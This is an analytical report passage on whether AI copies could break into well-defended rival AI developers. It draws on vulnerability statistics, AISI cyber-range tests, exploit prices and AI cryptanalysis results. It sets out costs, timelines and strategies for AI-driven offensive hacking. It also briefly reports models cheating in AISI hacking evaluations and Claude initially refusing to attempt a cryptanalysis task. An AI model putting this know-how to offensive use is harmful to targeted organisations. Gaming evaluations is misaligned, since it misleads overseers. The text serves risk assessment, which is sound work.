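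The list is impractical even for real computers, which have limited memory. By Spring's calculation, a program with 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10 to the power of 8.4 billion possible states, far too many to check. Spring also tries to apply the mathematical meaning of "dense", in which another element always lies between any two, as with fractions. This doesn't work because vulnerabilities have no natural order, so the word can only be used in its everyday sense.

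The argument shows that nobody can be certain of having found every flaw in software of this kind. It doesn't show that any particular program has another one, and Spring acknowledges that engineers can prove some programs free of particular kinds of flaw. It also gives an attacker with a deadline little assurance of finding a flaw in time. A program could have an endless supply of flaws, each so unlikely to be found that thousands of copies would find none in three months. Spring leaves open whether defenders can make the next flaw cost an attacker more than it is worth. That would be especially hard if the attacker were a developer trying to stop every rival, because such a developer would pay far more for a flaw than a criminal would.

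Measurements don't settle the dispute either. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software. Another found that vulnerabilities declined in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after years of audits. Some people now expect vulnerabilities to run out once AI has searched all existing code.

Another clue to how many flaws exist is how often different searchers find the same one. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. If they mark 100 fish, release them, and later find marks on 10 of the next 100 they catch, the lake probably holds about 1,000. Likewise, if hackers rarely find the same flaws, there are probably many to find. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days each year.

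Spring warns against applying the fish method to fuzzing, partly because the searches aren't independent. Hackers who use the same tools on the same program will find the same flaws even if it has many others, while hackers who study different programs will seldom find the same ones even if each program has few.

The rediscovery rate also matters because an attacker who wants to hit every rival at once has to save up flaws until the day of the attack, and someone else could find and report one in the meantime. If 5.7 percent of flaws are rediscovered each year, and the rediscoveries are independent, an attacker holding ten flaws has an 86 percent chance of keeping all of them private for three months and a 56 percent chance of doing so for a year.

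That estimate predates AI searches, and the rediscovery rate seems to be rising. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic is seeing more rediscovery as models improve and no longer assumes that others are unlikely to find the same flaws. Starting in January 2027, the company will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to the software's maintainers, instead of 90. If the annual rate were ten times the old estimate, the chance of keeping all ten flaws private for three months would fall to 12 percent.

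Anthropic's public ledger of findings had two duplicates on September 8 and more than 1,650 on November 2, over a fifth of its 7,349 entries, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so some of the increase may come from late labeling.

### What AI searches cost and find

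Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about 1,000 times for less than $20,000 in total, which produced several dozen findings besides the most serious one, a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash other people's machines over the internet. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be, so the price of the whole search is a better guide to the cost of finding it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities in addition to the 16-year-old one that automated tools had missed.

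At that price, the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard state operation would pay for 500 searches the size of the OpenBSD one. But finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a useful exploit. The old OpenBSD flaw causes crashes but doesn't give an attacker control, and Carlini and colleagues think the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

The age of these flaws shows that serious flaws can remain after a search stops finding any. Both programs had been through years of expert review or heavy fuzzing before a different kind of searcher found them. A similar gap appeared between two AI models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of May 2026, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

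Public records show a similar pattern. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. People also reported several times as many severe flaws as before that had been in widely used code for at least a decade.

Anthropic has searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and counts the "candidates" it finds, which its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has yet checked. The total was 23,019 in May, 26,153 in early September and 37,966 on November 2, so it rose by about 3,100 in three and a half months and then by about 11,800 in eight weeks. The search doesn't appear to be running out of flaws. But the total combines the work of several models, and Anthropic's effort may have changed too, so we can't tell from it how much a second search of the same code would find.

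Many of the candidates are probably real. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94.2 percent as valid. In Anthropic's May update, reviewers had checked 1,752 that the model rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6 percent to be real flaws, but only 62.4 percent to be that severe. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so these rates may not hold for the rest.

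Software maintainers can be harder to convince. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity.

Organizations searching their own software have reported much larger numbers. Project Glasswing gives companies and other groups access to Anthropic's strongest models for defensive work. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. An outside attacker would probably find fewer flaws in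 the same software, because the partners can read their own private code. Simecek and colleagues report that AISLE's system had found 287 publicly registered vulnerabilities in 78 open-source projects by July, 134 of them high or critical in severity.

VulnCheck, which is less impressed by Anthropic's results, traced 442 publicly registered vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them. That is a fair reason to doubt that most of these flaws are valuable to attackers. It is weaker evidence of what a hostile search would yield, because Anthropic reports its findings so that others can fix them, while an attacker would pick out the few most useful flaws and keep them secret.

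## When an attack needs a rare exploit

An attacker would probably need a chain of new exploits to break into a rival AI program that installs security updates within hours, exposes almost nothing to the internet, and gives every employee a physical security key, so that a stolen password is useless by itself. If the software has no ordinary mistakes left in the places that matter, the only way in may be a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

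A new kind of attack on something every rival relies on, such as a processor design or an encryption method, could also replace many of the separate exploits that their different software would otherwise require. If only a superhuman mind could discover that attack, it would be insight-limited.

### How state hackers get in

In a public talk in January 2016, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's (NSA) hacking unit, said that on big corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day", because other routes are easier, less risky and more productive. He rejected the idea that states rely on zero-days as a "skeleton key", according to Motherboard's *NSA's Hacker-in-Chief*. The Register (2016) reports that one of the other routes is a known flaw that the target hasn't patched. GovTech's *NSA's Hacker-in-Chief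 Offers Cyberprotection Advice* also mentions emails that persuade someone to open a malicious attachment, and SQL injection, a way of extracting data from a website's database.

Joyce had a reason to play down zero-days, since critics were accusing the NSA of hoarding them. His account is also ten years old, and many break-ins now involve exploits of one kind or another. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports how attackers first got in, covering the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025 and could trace to a starting point.

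| First step | Share of intrusions |
|---|---|
| Exploit of a publicly registered flaw | 32% |
| Voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone) | 11% |
| Access gained earlier by another attacker | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Malicious or hacked websites | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insiders | 6% |
| Access through another company | 5% |
| Other, including SQL injection and password guessing | 13% |

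The first row combines zero-days with flaws that the victim could have patched, so zero-days were the recorded first step in at most 32 percent of these cases. In some of the intrusions that began with another attacker's access, that attacker may have used a zero-day to get in.

The telecom company Verizon, which compiles breach data from many organizations, reports a similar figure. In its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 percent in the previous edition. Stolen credentials were the first step in 13 percent of breaches but played some part in 39 percent, according to the password-management company Passwork. CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute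 the rise in exploitation mainly to organizations falling behind on patches, which suggests that known flaws contributed more than zero-days.

Attackers now start using a vulnerability an average of seven days before a patch exists, according to Mandiant's *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), but that average describes when attackers first use each flaw, not how many break-ins happen before the patch. For example, Mandiant found that at least four groups had probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software as a zero-day before SAP fixed it in April 2025, and that six more groups used it afterward, when they no longer needed a zero-day.

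Google counted only 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). It attributed at least ten to espionage groups linked to China and nine to groups that were probably or certainly after money, so states aren't the only attackers that use them. The count includes only zero-days that someone detected and disclosed, so the true number is higher.

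Finding a zero-day, a flaw nobody has reported yet, doesn't always take ingenuity either. Many zero-days in business software came from basic mistakes, such as not checking what a user had typed in, and didn't take superhuman insight to find.

### Why a well-defended target may differ

Most victims are easier to break into than the program in the example, so these percentages may be a poor guide to attacks on it. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts by ordinary routes and 100 with zero-days against each of two targets. Against a typical company, 50 of the ordinary attempts and five of the zero-day attempts work, so zero-days account for 9 percent of the successes. Against a hardened target, five zero-day attempts still work, but only one ordinary attempt does. Zero-days now account for 83 percent of the successes, although the attackers are no better at using them. Incident counts also miss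 break-ins that nobody noticed, and those may have used the rarest exploits.

Phones and web browsers better show what happens when defenders block the easy attacks. Charrier and colleagues report that several exploit chains from 2025 combined three or more vulnerabilities, partly because phone makers had blocked simpler attacks. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the year's zero-days, far less than in 2021 and 2022. The researchers take this drop as a sign that hardening works, though attackers may also have become better at hiding.

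Attackers also went around the strongest defenses. A browser runs code from websites inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to protect the rest of the machine. All of the escapes that Google analyzed in 2025 went through parts of the operating system or hardware that the browser depends on, and none used a general flaw in the sandbox itself. In these cases, better defenses meant that attackers had to search more widely and find more flaws, which mostly takes more labor.

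An AI company's private software may be easier to attack than its browsers. Building an exploit costs about the same however many organizations use the software, so Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers have concentrated on popular products and left niche systems alone. A tool that only one company uses may have escaped attack because it wasn't worth a hacker's time. An attacker set on stopping that company would have a reason to study the tool, and cheap AI labor would make that affordable. But the attacker might first need a copy of the code. Charrier and colleagues suspect that one campaign linked to China stole technology companies' source code partly to look for new zero-days in it.

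The few known attacks on AI companies have had mixed results. OpenAI models used a zero-day to get into Hugging Face. A criminal who tried to get an unreleased Claude model failed, but that was one attacker working for a few days.

### How new kinds of attack arise

Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, are probably the best-known examples of a new kind of attack. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions it will need next and carries them out early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces in the processor's fast memory. Another program can detect these traces by measuring small timing differences. Meltdown let an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Spectre caused other programs to leak their secrets. Even software without bugs could be vulnerable, because the weakness was in how the processor worked.

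The Meltdown flaw had been in nearly every Intel processor since 1995. Then three teams found it independently within about a year: Jann Horn at Google, researchers at the German company Cyberus Technology, and a group at Graz University of Technology in Austria. Horn also found Spectre, as did a separate group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher.

The teams worked separately, but they all built on earlier research. Kocher had shown in 1996 that the time a computer takes to encrypt something can reveal the key. Over the next two decades, researchers learned to extract secrets from the traces that programs leave in fast memory. In July 2017, the security researcher Anders Fogh published a failed attempt to read protected memory in much the way that Meltdown does. The Graz team later said that discussions with Fogh had led to its discovery.

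The Rowhammer attack, by contrast, was developed in steps that each took expertise, but no single person had to work out all of them. Memory chips store data as electric charge in rows of tiny cells, and repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charge in neighboring rows and change their data. Chip engineers knew of the effect as a reliability problem, and Intel applied for patents on countermeasures in 2012. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, two Google researchers used it to take control of a computer.

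These cases suggest that a new kind of attack can be found once enough groundwork exists, and that several skilled people may then find it at about the same time. That favors labor, because AI copies can read all the groundwork and try many combinations of it. But the history includes only attacks that people found, so we can't tell from it whether there are others that no human would ever think of. The groundwork for Meltdown also took more than 20 years, and some of it had to be done in sequence, so a developer with only three months in 2005 might have failed with any number of human-level workers.

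How many new classes of attack AI copies find could depend heavily on whether they think differently from one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 specialists together find one new class every ten years, or one per 1,000 years of individual work. Working day and night, 10,000 AI copies would do about 11,000 working years of research in three months. If they searched as independently as the specialists, they would find about 11 new classes on average. If shared blind spots and duplicated work made them only 1 percent as productive, they would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one.

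Something like independent discovery has already happened with AI. Scientific American describes two groups of researchers who separately used the same OpenAI model to solve the same cryptography problem. Ragavan had the model work in two-hour stretches, checking and redirecting it between them, while Ananth and Sahai used a system built to help models propose and criticize solutions. A model can evidently find the same idea under quite different working methods. But because both groups used the same model, their results are weaker evidence that other models or people would have found the idea too.

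A new class of attack may also not be enough by itself. In their usual forms, Meltdown, Spectre and Rowhammer can help an intruder gain further access to a machine, but only if the intruder is already running code on it.

### What prices and development times suggest

Exploit brokers buy exploits from their developers and sell them to governments. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for exploits that would take over an iPhone. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, offered up to $20 million for phone exploit chains in 2023. At Crowdfense's top price, RAND's $10 million budget for a standard state operation would buy only one exploit, while its $1 billion budget for a top-priority operation would buy more than 140.

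High prices show that these exploits are scarce, but not whether the shortage is of labor or of insight. At $200 an hour, $7 million would buy 35,000 hours of labor, which 10,000 AI copies could supply in three and a half hours if they could divide the work perfectly. The real amount of labor is probably lower, because the price also covers the seller's profit, legal risk and exclusive access for the buyer. The price should already include failed searches, though, since sellers have to recover those costs.

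These are advertised prices rather than recorded sales, and they date from before AI began finding vulnerabilities in large numbers. They also cover only exploits that people know how to make, not attacks that nobody has thought of.

Development times suggest that much of the work is within ordinary human ability once someone has found a suitable flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, found that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took a median of 22 days. At that rate, a chain of three exploits developed one after another would take about 66 days of human work. An AI working five times as fast would need about 13 days, and extra copies could try several chains at once. However, the exploits all came from one group's collection, and the median leaves out the time spent finding the flaw and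 any attempts that never produced an exploit.

### New attacks found by AI

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of a widely used method for encrypting and digitally signing data. RSA relies on the difficulty of working out which two primes were multiplied to make a very large number, and longer keys use larger numbers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents worked with cryptographers and that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

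The basic method for forging a signature without factoring the key dates from 2007, but researchers first reported carrying it out on a 1024-bit key in September 2026 (Schneier, 2026). They used 1,380 core-years of computing over five months, where a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that two DeepMind agents repeated the attack on the same key in less than four days, using 391 core-years. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own errors.

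Most of that improvement came from better code and better-organized computing, not from a new way to break RSA. The agents did skilled engineering, DeepMind supplied up to 300,000 processor cores, and people had already published the method and set a record to beat.

The attack also needs about four billion responses from the system that holds the secret key. DeepMind used a software stand-in for that system. A real one that answered 1,000 requests a second would take 46 days, and adding more AI copies would not make it answer faster.

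DeepMind's second result is closer to a new idea. It would cut the computing needed to factor each 1024-bit key to about a thirtieth, after preparatory work that takes about as much computing as breaking one key in the usual way. Breaking 100 keys would then take a little more computing than breaking four does now. Nobody has yet run the method on real keys. Antipov reports that factoring one key takes an estimated 500,000 to a million core-years, so even four keys' worth of computing would be enormous. A well-defended AI program is also unlikely to depend on keys this short.

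Other results show AI finding new ideas with much less guidance. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method that had been through two years of expert review. The attack cuts the work of breaking HAWK's smallest keys from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, though larger keys remain impractical to break. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The person overseeing the work wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice.

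Running more than one copy of the model helped. Two copies investigated the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

The same model also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data, by a factor of 200 to 800. The faster attack has no practical use, because this version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten and the attack still needs an impossible amount of data. But the model found the new step itself, working in a system built by a researcher who sent it a few short messages of direction and encouragement.

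Those short messages may have mattered a lot. At first, Claude insisted that nobody could improve on the existing attacks and wouldn't seriously try, and it took a person with no expertise in cryptography to get it past that. If every copy starts with the same false belief, a thousand copies may all give up at the same point. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) likewise finds that AI agents already invent new techniques for breaking codes, but that models without a purpose-built system around them stall on hard problems.

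By late November, AI didn't always need even that much human direction. Google's Cogentic system, a group of AI agents, produced a proof that, if correct, improves a 1992 limit on the time needed to factor large numbers. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), people gave it only the initial instruction, and Google had not yet released the files for checking the proof by computer. Even a correct proof wouldn't break RSA in practice, partly because codebreakers already had a method that seemed to work about that fast. A few days later, Anthropic said it had developed an algorithm that lowered its long-term confidence in two major standards meant to resist quantum computers. The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that the algorithm posed no practical threat either, and that a rumor of a break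 in 2048-bit RSA appeared to be false.

None of these results would get an attacker into a rival's systems today, but searching for more is cheap for a leading developer. The AES work used about a billion tokens, or roughly 17 years of human work at Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens a day. OpenAI's estimated output in 2025 would have been enough for 19,000 projects of that size every day, though at $100,000 each, a day's projects would have cost $1.9 billion.

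Checking the results could take longer than producing them. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack, which nobody can run in full. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because a computer can run all of it. Attackers could also test most exploits by running them on their own copy of the target's software, if they could get one. Testing on the target itself might alert the defenders.

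## Whether more copies can replace a better model

When an AI keeps failing at some step of an attack, its developer can run more copies of it or wait for a better model. More copies are enough if the AI fails mostly through bad luck, but they won't help if it can't do the step at all.

### What repeated attempts can do

If each independent attempt in a labor-scalable search has a 1 percent chance of success (p = 0.01), the earlier formula gives about a 95 percent chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds.

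An average score over many tasks often doesn't show whether a model fails by chance or because it can't do some of the tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts. If it has a 5 percent chance of success in each attempt at any task, making 25 attempts per task would raise the share of tasks it solves at least once to about 72 percent. But if it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, that share would stay at 5 percent.

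Copies of a real model fall somewhere between these extremes. They don't all do the same thing, because a model chooses its words partly at random, and an early choice can lead one copy toward the answer and another away from it. But the copies share blind spots, which limit how much adding more of them can help.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of success per attempt against 60 percent of targets and no chance against the rest, so its average chance per attempt is 0.6 percent. The table compares it with a model that has a 0.6 percent chance per attempt against every target.

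| Attempts per target | Same chance against every target | No chance against 40% of targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 45% | 38% |
| 300 | 84% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 60% |

The two models look the same after one attempt but very different after a thousand. Most tests of AI hacking stop at about ten attempts, which is too few to show whether a model's chance of success is zero. A model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all ten 60 percent of the time.

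### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured how extra computation and newer models affect AI hacking. It used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. The Last Ones represents a company network of about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI first estimated that this would take a human expert 14 hours, then raised the estimate to 20. Cooling Tower has seven steps and represents an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

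AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. Newer models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single run reached 22 steps. On the industrial range, the latest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

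In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. By July, the best US models were averaging 28.5 steps, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

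| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |
| Best US models (by July 2026) | 100 million | 28.5 |

Ten times as many tokens gave Opus 4.6 about six more steps. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, gained another six with no increase in tokens.

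A task can quickly go from impossible for a model to possible but unreliable. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested couldn't complete the Cooling Tower task. A later version of the same model completed it in three of ten attempts, and another task, The Last Ones, in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

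More copies can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best model that UK AISI and CAISI tested did so in seven of ten. If those are the true rates, an attacker who wanted a 99 percent chance of success would need 44 copies of Kimi K3 or four of the better model. But one success in ten attempts is also consistent with a true rate of 0.25 percent, in which case the attacker would need about 1,800 copies.

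Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that such a stall could mean the model either lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long operation on track.

### The price of further progress

AISI describes the gains from extra tokens as log-linear, which means that multiplying the tokens by a given factor always adds about the same amount of progress. For Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the results fit roughly

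steps = 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million)

By this formula, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps on average, or 380 times AISI's limit. AISI puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85, so the longer run would cost around $32,000. The cost grows exponentially, but it starts low enough that $32,000 would be a minor expense for a leading developer.

Time is a bigger problem. In AISI's latest tests, a newer model used about 4.7 million tokens an hour. At that speed, a single run of 38 billion tokens would take 11 months. Running 380 copies with 100 million tokens each would take less than a day for the same price, but each copy would begin at the first step, and the copies would still average 16 steps. Much of the gain from a long run comes from the AI building on what it has already learned, and extra copies don't shorten that serial work.

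The formula extends far beyond anything AISI measured, and later steps may be harder than earlier ones. It also assumes a model that is already fairly capable. For GPT-4o, a 59 percent gain would be only one step. If GPT-4o gained one step for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would need about a quadrillion tokens to match what Opus 4.6 did with 10 million. By Epoch AI's estimate, that is more than seven weeks of GPT-5's total output.

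A very cheap model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. A 100-million-token run of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, costs $1.19, so an attacker could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But it made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the leading models when it came out in 2025. If DeepSeek V4-Pro can't do one of the later steps, running it another 70 times won't help.

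On shorter hacking tasks, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 percent of tasks could be solved only with more than 10 million tokens. AISI did the work with Irregular, a company that tests AI security. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as runs become long enough to finish the task. It eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or reached a problem it can't solve. At that point, a developer would do better to start a fresh copy than to continue the old run.

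### Longer tasks need more tokens

Tasks that take people longer also take AI more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the two for 78 hacking tasks and 211 software engineering tasks, using the fewest tokens with which any model solved each one. The relationship is a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. Scaling up from that figure, an operation the size of SolarWinds, estimated at 64,000 hours, would take 8.5 billion to 96 billion tokens and cost $7,000 to $82,000 at the price of Opus 4.6. AISI's rougher guide is that a week of human work takes billions of tokens. At one billion a week, the same operation would cost about $1.4 million, well below the $10 million budget RAND gives for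 a standard state operation.

These are long extrapolations from tasks that mostly take hours. They also don't account for the possibility that the model can't do the task at all. AISI's trend includes only tasks that some model solved, so it would leave out a task that needed an idea no model could come up with.

AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted.

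Raising the token limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increases the time horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14 hours, according to AISI. At one doubling every 4.7 months, newer models would take about 13 months to make the same sevenfold gain with the original limit.

But a developer with an old model can't count on extra computation to make up for each year it falls behind. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the developer with the best model gains the most from additional computation. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with the larger token limit.

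The measurements are becoming less useful as models improve. Only six of the hacking tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the small limit. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so some scores may be too high.

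### When a new model does what earlier ones couldn't

The best evidence that some tasks need a better model comes from tests of exploit development, where the AI is told about a vulnerability and must write a working exploit for it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with other models on several sets of these problems in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). Cheng and most of the team work at Anthropic, but outside researchers created the two main tests.

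ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each one, the model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that fixed it. A program then checks how far the model's exploit gets, up to full control of that part of the browser. Each model had six attempts at each vulnerability.

Mythos Preview gained full control with 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The other models never did when using the same software tools, though one succeeded with two vulnerabilities when guided by its developer's own tools. All the models could trigger the vulnerabilities, so they differed in how often they could use them to gain full control.

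That makes 246 attempts by each of the other models without a full success. If a model's chance had been 1 percent per attempt, it would have failed all 246 only 8 percent of the time, so the average chance was probably lower, though it may not have been zero. At 0.1 percent, 3,000 attempts at each vulnerability would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and a developer with thousands of copies could make that many. Nobody has published a test with that many attempts.

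ExploitGym is broader, covering 898 vulnerabilities in widely used software, and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had the same small chance with every vulnerability, about 12 attempts at each would have let it match Mythos Preview. The ExploitBench results suggest that its chances varied widely from one vulnerability to another.

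In a third test, models tried to steal simulated money from 12 smart contracts, programs that manage digital currency. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. Every other model failed to exploit one particular contract in eight attempts.

Other models soon gained the new ability. By July, the most capable models that UK AISI and CAISI tested on ExploitBench were gaining full control with an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Kimi K3, which had completed The Last Ones once, did so with none. Copies of Kimi K3 might therefore replace a better model for moving through a weakly defended network, but not for building the exploit that gets an attacker past a browser's defenses.

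The exploits did not necessarily take superhuman insight. Human experts had already thought of the plan behind one of Mythos Preview's, and the difficulty was in making it work. Seunghyun Lee, one of the creators of ExploitBench, had discussed that plan with another expert, and they quickly dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out.

### A network with no planned way in

Both of AISI's early ranges contain a route that their designers built for the attacker to find. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with no such route. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The AI has to gain control of the Windows computers in the research network.

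The range took five months to build, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that weren't cut short by a technical fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

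GPT-5.6 Sol is strong enough to nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. On the harder network, where Sol had no successes, its successor succeeded on every attempt, which does not look like a gradual rise in luck. The Astra models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had never seen on its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

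Still, the failures don't prove that more copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been useless. If it made 12 attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, it could have failed them all even with a 20 percent chance of success each time. With a 1 percent chance, 300 attempts would probably have produced at least one success. At $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run, those attempts would have cost about $129,000.

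A better model also saves time in a way that extra copies can't. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve the range, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. Three copies of GPT-6 Astra running in parallel would not have closed that gap, because each would still have had to work through the network in sequence.

### What the simulated networks lack

The biggest thing missing from all three ranges is a defender who responds. Zero Energy has automatic security software, but nobody reacts to its warnings. On The Last Ones, the AI isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Real networks are also larger and messier, and most depend on cloud services that Zero Energy doesn't include.

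Two other things made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, and one of Windows' stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

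However, AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a bigger budget or a person guiding the AI could improve them.

The lack of defenders matters especially for repeated attempts, because each failure on a real network may raise the alarm. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt after another, each with a chance p of success, and each failure has a chance d of alerting defenders who shut the attacker out for good. With no limit on the number of attempts, the chance of getting in is

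p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

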